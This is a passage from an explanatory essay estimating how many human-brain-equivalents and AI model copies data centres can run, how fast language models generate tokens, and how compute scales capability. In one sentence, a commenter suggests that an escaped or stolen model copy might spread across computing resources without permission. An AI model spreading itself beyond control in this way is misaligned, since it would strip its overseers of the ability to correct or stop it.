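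The power row shows how many human brains could run on the site's electricity, regardless of how much computing the chips do with it. It is most useful alongside the other rows, for comparing the chips' efficiency with the brain's. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the site uses about 750 watts per brain-equivalent, 38 times what a brain uses. At 10^13 FLOP/s, it would use 7.5 watts, so the chips would already be more efficient than the brain. That is hard to reconcile with the view that evolution brought the brain close to the physical limits of efficiency.

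The counts based on arithmetic all assume that chips run at their peak rate. Real programs don't reach it because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If the site averaged a third of its peak, it would run about 420,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each instead of 1.3 million. Epoch AI also points out that operators can divide a data centre among users, so the whole site isn't always working on one thing. Colossus 2, for example, serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner.

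Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 cost $35.8 billion to build. At peak rates, that is about $33,000 per brain-equivalent if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, or $3.3 million if it performs 10^17. Many professionals earn more than the lower figure in a year, but at the higher figure an artificial worker would be a luxury. Estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 10,000, so errors in the size of the site barely affect this comparison. Epoch AI reports that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

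### From one training run to millions of copies

The counts so far take the brain as the unit. Someone with a finished model can count the other way, by asking how many copies the hardware can run and how many people's work they do. The number is large because training a model takes far more computation than a year of using one copy of it. The following formula gives the work that a training run's worth of computation would buy:

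worker-years = training FLOP ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per worker-year)

Here FLOP without "/s" means a total number of operations. To process one token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses, or about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training takes about three times as many operations per token, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

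The number of tokens in a worker-year is a matter of judgement. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, treats 500 words a second as 50 times human thinking speed. This implies that a person thinks at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. That is roughly 100 million tokens over 2,000 working hours.

Suppose a model uses a trillion parameters for each token and trains on 100 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 10^26 FLOP. A worker-year of 10^8 tokens, at 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, takes 2 × 10^20 FLOP. Training therefore takes as much compute as three million worker-years.

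The size of the model cancels out of this calculation, since doubling the number of parameters doubles the compute needed both to train the model and to run it. That leaves the amount of text. In training, the model processes a million times as many tokens as a person does in a year of work, and each token takes three times as much compute as it does when the model is run.

At a third of its peak rate, the example site would finish this training run in about 17 days. If it then ran copies of the model just as efficiently for another 17 days, they would do the three million worker-years of work. In practice they would probably do less, because generating text usually uses the chips less efficiently than training does. The rack described earlier ran 200 instances that each generated 50 tokens a second, for a total of 10,000 tokens a second. For a model that uses a trillion parameters per token,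 this is about 11% of the rack's peak rate, or a third of the efficiency assumed for training. At that efficiency, the copies would do about one million worker-years of work in 17 days.

In a year, 7,000 such racks would run 1.4 million instances and do about 22 million worker-years of work. Each instance counts as about 16 workers because it writes nearly four times as fast as a person is assumed to think, and never stops. The 1.4 million instances are close to the 1.3 million brains in the table only by coincidence. The 22 million worker-years are more than a hundred times the roughly 200,000 expert-years of work in one year implied by Genewein and colleagues' bar for superintelligence.

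This comparison assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a person's, which is the weakest part of the method. A model may write pages of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a specialist reaches immediately, or try a task 20 times before it succeeds. If the model needed 100 tokens for each of a person's, the site would do 220,000 worker-years of work in a year, barely above the threshold. The formula also doesn't account for work the model cannot do at all. Memory limits the number of instances too, because each must store its context. A rack can hold fewer instances when each keeps a long record of a large project.

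### Why published counts differ

One of the highest counts comes from Karnofsky's 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that whoever built the first human-level system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He assumed 10^30 FLOP for training and 10^14 FLOP/s for each copy, adapting both figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, of running time. That many copies would be more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

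Most of this comes from the size of the training run. Karnofsky was imagining a system built around 2036, and his 10^30 FLOP is about 1,700 times the training run in the example above. The example site would need 25 years at its peak rate to complete it. Dividing the example's 6 × 10^26 FLOP by Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s per copy gives only enough computation to run about 190,000 copies for a year. His estimate therefore applies to the hardware he expected in the 2030s, and one of today's sites could not run that many copies. He also assumed that each copy needs a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, which makes his count ten times higher.

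In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects fewer but faster copies. He repeats his earlier definition of "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. He says the resources used to train it could run "millions of instances", which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million instances at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people. He later asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses, but doesn't explain how he chose that number.

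Speed accounts for most of the difference between Amodei's figures and the worked example. Two million instances at 10 times human speed would write about 270 million tokens a second, nearly four times the example site's 70 million. At 100 times human speed they would need almost 40 such sites, unless the model took less computing power to run. AI 2027 assumes that large gains in algorithmic efficiency will make this possible. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power.

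Other researchers start from the text that AI systems already produce. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by Epoch AI in October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla compare the tokens that a company's models process each day with the tokens a person effectively processes in a day of reading, thinking and writing. They estimate 7 million digital workers. The abstract gives tens of millions, but only "on a narrow set of tasks". The count depends on what the models can already do, whereas Karnofsky and Amodei both assume a future model that can do nearly everything.

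The highest and lowest numbers come from *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), which estimates how many AI systems will have traits such as stable goals, a personality and flexible intelligence, rather than how many brain-equivalents a data centre could hold. Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, counts these systems because people may owe them moral consideration. For 2030, the estimates based on demand have a median of 4.8 million digital minds and an upper end of 2.3 billion. The estimates based on the supply of chips are 44 million in a moderate scenario and 508 million in an optimistic one.

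The supply-based estimates depend mainly on two assumptions. In the moderate scenario, 0.01% of the world's AI computing power goes to digital minds, and each mind needs about as much computing power as Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. If all the world's AI chips ran such minds, the count for 2030 would be 10,000 times higher, at 440 billion. If each mind used a trillion parameters instead of seven billion, that count would fall by a factor of about 140, to roughly three billion. Shiller concludes that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that the number will depend more on whether people want AI systems that resemble persons.

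The demand-based estimates count roles rather than hours of work. Shiller assumes a virtual friend is active six hours a week, and counts it as one mind even if the same model and chips also serve a hundred other users. An instance in the worked example runs 168 hours a week, so the same hardware could support many more virtual friends than workers.

Researchers also disagree about whose hardware to include. *Counting AGIs* (Stewart Hunter and Taylor, 2024) includes only the computing power that trained the system, because rival companies will be competing for chips and a government might forbid running the model on machines it doesn't control. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* replied that the system might be confined to that hardware for only a few months, because a company whose model could do any remote job could outbid every other customer for cloud computing, and a stolen or escaped copy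 might spread without anyone's permission. Another commenter thought expansion would take longer, since cloud providers have contracts with other customers and the company would need time to earn the money.

If the commenter who expects a rapid spread is right, the relevant total is much larger than one site's. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. The H100 is an older NVIDIA GPU that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, so each one equals one brain on Carlsmith's best guess. This gives about 20 million brain-equivalents worldwide, which is 18 times as many as at Colossus 2 but still far fewer than Karnofsky's several hundred million.

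### How fast the count grows

All these numbers would soon be out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, based on trends in hardware, investment and algorithms, but the evidence for the three trends is uneven. Hardware has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, while the 2.5-fold yearly growth in investment covers only the last decade. For the threefold yearly gain in algorithms, they cite the fall in computation needed to train a model as good as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. More recent work on modern models suggests a sixfold yearly gain. Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainties compound when the factors are multiplied, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

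The growth of the largest sites fits this estimate fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. Multiplied by a threefold gain in algorithms, this again comes to about ten. The trend rests on only ten observations from a handful of sites, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, most estimates of yearly growth fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and two sites with more than three times its capacity to open around the end of that year.

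Better algorithms seem to be making models cheaper to run as well as to train. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that the cost of running openly available models falls by a factor of about three a year. If that continued for two years, the example site's chips could run about 12.6 million instances of an equally capable model, up from 1.4 million.

Growth in investment is the easiest of the three factors to doubt, since spending on chips cannot multiply by 2.5 every year indefinitely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without it, better hardware and algorithms would cut the cost of running a given model by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, computation that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If all three trends lasted ten years, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion. For every instance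 running now, it would then be possible to run more copies than there are people on Earth.

These projections assume that a data centre keeps running the same model, but its owner may switch to a better one that needs more computation. The number of copies the site can run is its effective compute divided by the compute each copy needs. If both grew tenfold a year, the number of copies would stay the same, though each would be more capable. Genewein and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and think it may apply most in contests such as cyber-defence, where attackers and defenders both have reason to run the strongest models as much as they can.

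Much of the new computing power may go to AI research or simulations instead of to running copies of AI models. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company will use 35% of its computing power for research experiments and 20% for generating training data, compared with 6% for running its AI researchers.

The first human-level system may need an especially large amount of hardware to run. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 blog post, predicts a fleet of about a million AGIs almost as soon as the first one exists, because the spare hardware to run them (the "overhang") will already be there. But it adds that many weaker models working together might reach human level before any single model does, and that each instance of such a system would need more hardware. Commenters on *Counting AGIs* make a similar point about models that reach human level only by using a lot of computation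 on every task.

If the first human-level system needed 100 times as much hardware per instance as the model in the example, the site could run only 14,000 instances. At tenfold growth a year, the largest site two years later could run 1.4 million.

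## How much faster than a brain silicon can think

The worked example simply assumed that each of its 1.4 million instances runs at 50 tokens a second. Some writers expect a machine mind to run thousands of times faster than a person, yet engineers work hard to get a single instance of a large language model past a thousand tokens a second. Much of this gap arises because the writers are mostly thinking about transistors, while the engineers are thinking about finished machines.

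### The argument from transistor speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the best-known version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website fills in the details on a page called *How smart could a superintelligence get?*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A transistor can switch on and off billions of times a second.
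2. Even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times a second.
3. Suppose it takes 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one spike.
4. At a billion operations a second, a machine could then do the work of a million successive spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that human-style thinking could run 10,000 times faster on existing hardware. Bostrom's hypothetical emulation, which writes a thesis in an afternoon, is sped up by the same factor. The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, that a thought is a chain of spikes and speeds up as much as each step does.

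The 1,000 operations happen one after another, and each can involve any number of transistors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors that represent the state of one neuron and change 1,000 times in a row for every spike. Doing more work in parallel takes more transistors but no more time. Their figure covers only the information a spike carries, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They would be surprised if that computation took well over a thousand further steps, because biological computation tends to be far more parallel than serial.

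Before the book appeared, Ege Erdil had called the comparison of clock speeds with firing rates "a sloppy argument" in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but the chip finishes almost nothing useful in one tick. Fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks. On NVIDIA's A100, an older GPU, multiplying two matrices took at least 4.5 microseconds, or about 100 microseconds if the chip was to work near its full rate. A model with 100 layers needs at least 200 of these multiplications in succession. At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds per token, which is 50 tokens a second.

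In December 2025, readers of the book argued about the passage online. Critics thought 1,000 operations were far too few, because one spike affects about a thousand synapses and simulating this might take millions or billions of transistor operations. Defenders answered that nearly all of those operations could happen at once. A multiplication takes around eight clock ticks, so 1,000 ticks are enough for more than a hundred multiplications in a row. One critic then withdrew his objection.

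Another participant's estimate that an H100 would be only ten times faster than neurons is too pessimistic. The participant calculated that the chip needs about a millisecond to update 7,000 neurons that all connect to one another, but that is the time it takes to multiply two 7,000-by-7,000 matrices. One update multiplies a matrix by a single column of numbers, which needs a 7,000th of the arithmetic.

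Yudkowsky and Soares say on the website that the comparison is "not meant to be a prediction" of how many operations fully simulating a neuron would take. They use the transistor as a lower bound on what physics allows. They also concede that the simplest design, with hard-wired circuits and neurons that are either on or off, probably wouldn't do what a brain does and couldn't learn.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim about physics. But the book applies the figure to "modern hardware", which many people will take to mean the hardware in today's data centres. No current AI system running on that hardware thinks anywhere near that fast.

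If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess, one running 10,000 times faster would need 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 56 of the example racks at their peak rate. The site could hold about 125 such minds, so a shortage of computing power is not what limits the speed. The harder problem is getting 56 racks to work on one train of thought.

### What limits the speed of a language model

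A language model produces each token by passing the previous one through every layer of its network in turn. According to *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026), generating *n* tokens therefore takes *n* sequential steps, however much parallel hardware is available.

For a single user, reading the model's parameters from memory for each token takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with seven billion parameters, which occupy 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An A100 reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so it needs about 7 milliseconds per token and can't exceed 145 tokens a second. Its arithmetic units could process roughly 10,000 tokens a second.

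Storing each parameter in fewer bits gives the chip less to read. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises the limit fourfold, about as much as two generations of NVIDIA hardware did (*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, 2026).

The other remedy is to spread the parameters over many chips, which can all read their shares at once. But each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts before the model can continue. *SiFAR* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the chips do this twice in every layer, once after the model draws on the earlier text and once after further processing. The messages are small and frequent, so delay matters more than the network's capacity to carry data. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that designers of supercomputer networks had concentrated much more on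 capacity than on delay.

Together, reading and exchanging set a minimum time:

time per token ≥ (bytes of parameters read ÷ memory bandwidth) + (layers × exchanges per layer × delay per exchange)

*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a fuller version that takes the time for reading or the time for arithmetic, whichever is longer.

Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, so it reads 100 gigabytes per token. It runs on a rack of 72 GPUs that each read 8 terabytes a second, or 576 terabytes a second together. The model has 100 layers, and the GPUs exchange data twice per layer, taking 5 microseconds each time. All of these inputs are assumptions. For each token, reading the parameters takes 0.17 milliseconds and the 200 exchanges take 1 millisecond, which limits the model to about 850 tokens a second.

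Ten racks would read the parameters in a tenth of the time, but the exchanges would still take a millisecond, so the limit would rise only to about 980 tokens a second. Adding more racks could not raise it above 1,000. The table varies one or two of the assumptions at a time.

| Hardware and model | Reading | Exchanges | Tokens per second, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rack, as above | 0.17 ms | 1.00 ms | 850 |
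| Ten racks, same delay per exchange | 0.02 ms | 1.00 ms | 980 |
| Ten racks, 10 microseconds more per exchange | 0.02 ms | 3.00 ms | 330 |
| One rack, 1.5 microseconds per exchange | 0.17 ms | 0.30 ms | 2,100 |
| One rack, model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits | 0.87 ms | 1.00 ms | 535 |

Five microseconds is a fair guess for current equipment. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reports 3.3 microseconds for a small exchange among eight of NVIDIA's B300 GPUs in one server, and about 2.5 microseconds on older GPUs. The paper's own software cut the delay on the B300s by a median of 29% across message sizes. An exchange among all 72 GPUs in a rack would probably take longer.

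The row in which ten racks are slower than one is the more realistic of the two. Erdil estimates from NVIDIA's networking software that each doubling of the number of servers adds 10 microseconds to every exchange of data between them. Each model therefore runs fastest on a certain number of GPUs, and adding more slows it down. Using outside analysts' description of GPT-4's design, he estimated that it would run fastest on 173 H100s, at 56 tokens a second.

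He also derives a rule of thumb that the minimum time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had minimum times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaled up from the smallest model, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

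Systems in service usually run well below these limits. In one workload that Wang and colleagues profiled, these exchanges took 11% of each 14.7-millisecond step. *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that communication could take 30 to 40% of the time. In the example above it takes 85%, because the formula leaves out other delays, such as those from software and from reading every user's stored context.

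This example also allows a fairer comparison with neurons than transistor speeds do. The model passes through 200 stages in 1.17 milliseconds, or about 6 microseconds per stage. A neuron takes one to ten milliseconds to respond to its inputs and be ready to fire again. If one stage is compared with one neural firing, the rack would be 170 to 1,700 times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure is 6 to 60 times higher than that. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a layer of a language model and a round of neural firing may do quite different amounts of work.

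### Speed for one user or output for many

Operators seldom run their hardware at its top speed for one user, because they would give up so much output. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) calculates the limits for 128 chips running Llama 3 405B, an openly available model with 405 billion parameters. Its authors work at NVIDIA, and the results come from a mathematical model rather than from tests on chips.

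| Length of each user's context | One user alone | As many users as memory allows |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 776 tokens/s | 337,000 tokens/s in total, 28 each |
| 128,000 tokens | 743 tokens/s | 16,000 tokens/s in total, 42 each |

With short contexts, the machine could serve about 12,000 users at 28 tokens a second each. Dedicating it to one user would make that user's instance 28 times faster but cut total output by a factor of about 430. To earn the same income, the operator would have to charge about 430 times as much per token.

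The loss of total throughput is much smaller for long contexts. Only about 380 users fit in memory when each has 128,000 tokens of text, so serving just one of them reduces total throughput by a factor of about 21. An instance that works on a large project for days is likely to have a long context, so running it fast sacrifices relatively little throughput on the kind of work where speed would be most useful.

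So far, operators have had little reason to pay for more speed than human readers need. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second, as the usual target for interactive services. A program that uses a model's output as input for its next step benefits from going faster than that, because a delay at each step lengthens the whole job.

Davies and colleagues think new designs could reach more than 2,000 tokens a second for a single user of a large model if exchanges take around one microsecond. They expect that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter contexts or a way to produce several tokens at once.

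### The fastest systems in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, lists OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra (Max), at 71 tokens a second. A slightly earlier page listed the same model at 54. The company's measurements vary with demand and with changes to the service.

Specialised hardware is much faster. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, so data can travel between distant parts of a model without leaving the chip. In May 2026, Cerebras announced that it had run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis confirmed this as the fastest result it had measured for a model of that size. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* mentions that Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The hardware therefore reads far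 fewer than the full trillion.

A rack that NVIDIA developed from the designs of the chip company Groq holds the speed record for a smaller model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covered the rack's presentation at an engineering conference, Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. The next-fastest public service reached 870. The comparison favours the rack, because it served one request at a time while the public services were handling other customers. NVIDIA also demonstrated 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, but nobody outside the company has verified that figure.

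The rack's 256 chips keep everything in on-chip memory, which can deliver a combined 40,000 terabytes a second. At that rate, reading the model's 31 gigabytes of parameters takes less than a microsecond. At the measured speed, each token took about 290 microseconds, so reading the parameters no longer limited the model's speed. A message takes 0.35 microseconds to travel between chips, and these delays, repeated in every layer, probably account for more of the time than reading does.

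The drawback is memory capacity, since all 256 chips together hold only 128 gigabytes, less than half as much as one of NVIDIA's latest GPUs. Tom's Hardware estimates that a large mixture-of-experts model would need more than a thousand of these chips, across several racks. NVIDIA gave no results for such a model.

These results exceeded Erdil's 2024 estimate of 50 tokens a second within about two years. He had assumed that a matrix multiplication is worth doing only if it keeps the chip busy. Speeds can be much higher if the operator tolerates idle arithmetic units or uses hardware designed to reduce delays. The results fit somewhat better with the limits that Davies and colleagues calculated, since the only claim above 10,000 tokens a second is for a fairly small model.

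Fast hardware is also spreading to leading commercial models. Tom's Hardware reports that Cerebras chips run the "Ultrafast" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Language models can probably be made faster still, because engineers have only recently begun to design for speed. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, lists ten ways to reduce delays, including shorter chains of reasoning, larger vocabularies that express more in each token, and chips with one model's parameters built permanently into their circuits. Gwern guesses that all ten together might cut the time for a programming task that took a language model 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Nobody has combined them, and several would make the model less accurate or impossible to update.

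### Human speed in tokens

Expressing these speeds as multiples of human speed requires an assumption about how many tokens a second a person produces. People speak English at about 150 words a minute and read it at about 240. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. For example, a fast typist at 120 words a minute types about ten characters a second, and each character of ordinary English carries only about one bit because the earlier text makes it fairly predictable. AI 2027 gives the highest of these figures, 10 words of thought a second.

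| Human activity | Tokens per second | GPT-6 Astra (71) | Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras (981) | Gemma 4 31B on Groq hardware (3,431) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second | 2.7 | 27 times | 370 times | 1,300 times |
| Speaking | 3.3 | 21 times | 290 times | 1,000 times |
| Reading | 5.3 | 13 times | 180 times | 640 times |
| Thinking, according to AI 2027 | 13 | 5 times | 74 times | 260 times |

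Every ratio changes by a factor of five depending on which human activity is used for comparison, and no activity is the correct one to use. Zheng and Meister's figure describes a person's output, such as keystrokes or decisions. Much more happens inside the head, and much of it never becomes words. A model that writes 20 times faster than a person talks could still take longer than an expert to reach the same conclusion, because it may need many more tokens.

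Differences in quality also complicate the comparison. Erdil pointed out that developers can always make a model faster by giving it fewer layers and accepting worse answers. The fastest system in the table runs the smallest model.

A machine that has only just reached human ability at a task might even be slower than people. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when programs on ordinary computers could match the top humans only if they had far more time. Beating Garry Kasparov at tournament speed that year took a supercomputer, Deep Blue.

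Unlike when it writes, a model can process a whole document in parallel when it reads. Cerebras tested Kimi with a 10,000-token input and a 500-token answer. Its hardware took 5.6 seconds to read the input, reason about it and write the answer, while the service run by Kimi's developer took 164 seconds. A person would need about half an hour just to read the input. On this task, the developer's service was therefore at least 11 times faster than a person and the Cerebras hardware at least 330 times faster, without accounting for the quality of the answer.

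Amodei's forecast of 10 to 100 times human speed looks fairly modest against these measurements. GPT-6 Astra is already near the bottom of that range by most of the comparisons in the table, and Kimi on Cerebras hardware is near the top or above it. The more demanding part of his forecast is that millions of instances would run at that speed at once, because the fastest hardware loses most of its output when it serves one user.

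Amodei isn't entirely consistent about the number. Later in the same essay he writes that AI systems can work hundreds of times faster than people, but he has his imagined country of geniuses take only ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. The lower figure may allow for time spent waiting on slower things.

### Signals across a head and across a hall

Legg's comparison of signal speeds gave silicon a ten-million-fold advantage, but signals also have much further to travel in a data centre than in a brain. A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second would cross a 15-centimetre brain in 15 milliseconds. (At Legg's figure of 30 metres a second it would take 5 milliseconds, and the fastest nerve fibres are quicker still.) Light in a glass fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so it crosses a 500-metre hall in 2.5 microseconds. This is 1/6,000 of the time the 10-metre-a-second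 nerve signal takes to cross the brain, even though the hall is more than 3,000 times as long.

Relative to how fast the parts work, however, a signal takes much longer to cross the hall than to cross the brain. A neuron that fires 100 times a second fires once or twice while a signal crosses the brain, whereas a GPU with a 1.5-gigahertz clock goes through nearly 4,000 clock cycles while a signal crosses the hall.

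A simulated brain that fills the hall could run at up to about 6,000 times human speed before signals between its most distant regions took longer, relative to the pace of its thoughts, than signals between the two sides of a real brain. At 10,000 times human speed, 15 milliseconds shrink to 1.5 microseconds, and light would cover only 300 metres in that time. A more compact machine could stay within that distance, and 56 racks fit easily into a much smaller space.

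The 4,000 ticks are why a data centre can't work as one enormous chip. Each GPU has to do thousands of ticks' worth of work on its own between messages from the far end of the building, or sit idle. A brain's slow neurons are better matched to its slow wiring, so distant regions can take part in the same quick judgement.

The speed of light is seldom the main limit on how fast current language models run. Wang and colleagues measured an exchange within a single server that took 3.3 microseconds, longer than light needs to cross the hall. Most of that time comes from the chips coordinating with one another. If engineers eliminated the coordination delay, distance would start to matter. A model that made 200 exchanges per token, each requiring a signal to cross the hall and return, could not exceed 1,000 tokens a second.

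A reader of Erdil's 2024 post who works on AI chips proposed getting round this by building a separate multiplier for every parameter. He calculated that a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need as much silicon as about 310,000 H100s. The model might then run one or two million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would be over a kilometre across, so the time light takes to cross it would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The reader answered that engineers would use thousands of smaller chips and put each layer of the model on its own cluster, which would keep most signals local.

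His design is physically plausible, though he assumed that each layer could finish in about ten clock ticks, which nobody has shown near this scale. He didn't expect anyone to build it. The same silicon would earn much more running many slower instances, and he saw little use for a machine that thinks a million times faster than anything it controls can move. Colossus 2 has about 440,000 GPUs, so one extremely fast instance would take up most of a very large data centre.

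### A year of thought every week

A less extreme case is a system that fits a subjective year into each week, which is 52 times human speed and well within Amodei's range. AI 2027 puts human thought at 13 tokens a second, so this system would need to generate about 700 tokens a second. Kimi already exceeds that on Cerebras hardware.

A year of work takes far fewer tokens than a year of continuous thought. At the earlier figure of 100 million tokens per working year, an instance running nonstop at 165 tokens a second could do a year's work in a week. At 71 tokens a second, GPT-6 Astra would take a little over two weeks. This again assumes that a model's token is worth as much as a person's.

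Such a system would be most valuable for problems in which every step depends on the one before. If a proof would take one mathematician ten years of continuous thought, a hundred equally able mathematicians may not finish it much sooner, but an instance running at 52 times human speed would need about ten weeks. Large programs, legal analysis and the study of existing data also involve long sequences of dependent steps. In a three-day crisis, the system could do as much thinking as a person does in about five months.

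The system would also spend a lot of time waiting. A colleague who took an hour to answer a question would keep it waiting for two subjective days, and one who replied the next morning might keep it waiting for nearly a month. A half-hour software test would last 26 subjective hours. The owner could give the system other work in the meantime, but a project that had to wait like this at every step would hardly go any faster.

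Memory would be another difficulty. An instance stores data for every token in its context, and by Davies and colleagues' figures Llama 3 405B uses about 16 gigabytes for 64,000 tokens. At that rate, a working year of 100 million tokens would take up about 25 terabytes, nearly twice the GPU memory of the example rack. A person's brain changes over a year of work on a problem, but the instance would have to discard most of its reasoning and rely on notes, or its developers would have to train it on what it had learned.

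Running at a subjective year per week would not necessarily enable a system to solve problems that it could not solve at normal speed with enough time. It also would not speed up physical processes, which Amodei names as a limit on his own forecast. A six-week laboratory experiment would last six subjective years.

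## Whether more hardware makes a single mind smarter

Some problems may need a better mind, not just a faster one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after "a thousand years of doggy living". He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He called a human-level mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman". He thought "strong superhumanity" would take more than a higher clock speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Toby Walsh later argued similarly that a dog will never beat a decent human chess player, however fast it thinks.

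Extra time helps a person much more than it helps a dog, because people can use language and writing to record what they have worked out and to follow arguments far too long to hold in their heads. A machine at human level would have the same advantage. Nobody knows whether some ideas are as far beyond people as chess is beyond dogs. If some are, such a machine might never reach them just by running faster.

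### Speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter examined what changes when a thinking system runs faster. If the system and its surroundings speed up equally, only someone with an outside clock would notice. If the system alone runs ten times faster, it has ten times as long to think between observations, so its decisions should be better reasoned, but each subjective hour brings a tenth as much new information. Speeding up only the surroundings gives the system more information per subjective hour and less time to think between observations, as when slow colleagues start to answer promptly. Hutter suspected that both kinds of gain run out, because extra thinking helps only so much when information is limited, and a system with limited computing power can use only so much information.

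Genewein and colleagues pointed out that adding copies does not make an individual mind smarter either. Hutter's reason is that each copy has no more computing power than before.

Hutter still found it hard to distinguish clearly between speed and intelligence. If two programs always give the same answers and one is faster, it is unclear whether the faster one is more intelligent. Many AI programs also give better answers the longer they run, so a faster computer lets them give a better answer by the same deadline, provided they can use the extra computation well.

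More hardware can make one of today's language models smarter in two main ways. The developer can train a larger model, or the operator can let a finished model think for longer about each problem.

### Training a larger model

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with a loss of 2.7 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about 15 (e^2.7) equally likely tokens.

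Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found that, with enough data and a model of the right size, the loss follows a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is the computation used for training and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is 0.89. If all 7,000 racks at the example site trained one model for the same time as a single rack, they would use 7,000 times as much computation and cut the loss by 36%, since 7,000^−0.05 is 0.64. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation.

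The law has to break down eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore gives a basic form with a floor, L∞:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

Only the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as computation grows. The slope α varies between experiments, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the formula as a local description of the data, not a universal law. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reports exponents of 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model. At those exponents, 7,000 times as much computation would remove 75 to 79% of the loss above the floor.

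The two laws look very different but can give similar predictions. Suppose the floor is 1.7 and a small model has a loss of 2.7. With 7,000 times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts a loss of about 1.7, and the Chinchilla exponents predict about 1.9. Either way, the model's uncertainty falls from the equivalent of choosing among about 15 equally likely tokens to choosing among six or seven. With another tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues' law would put the loss below the floor.

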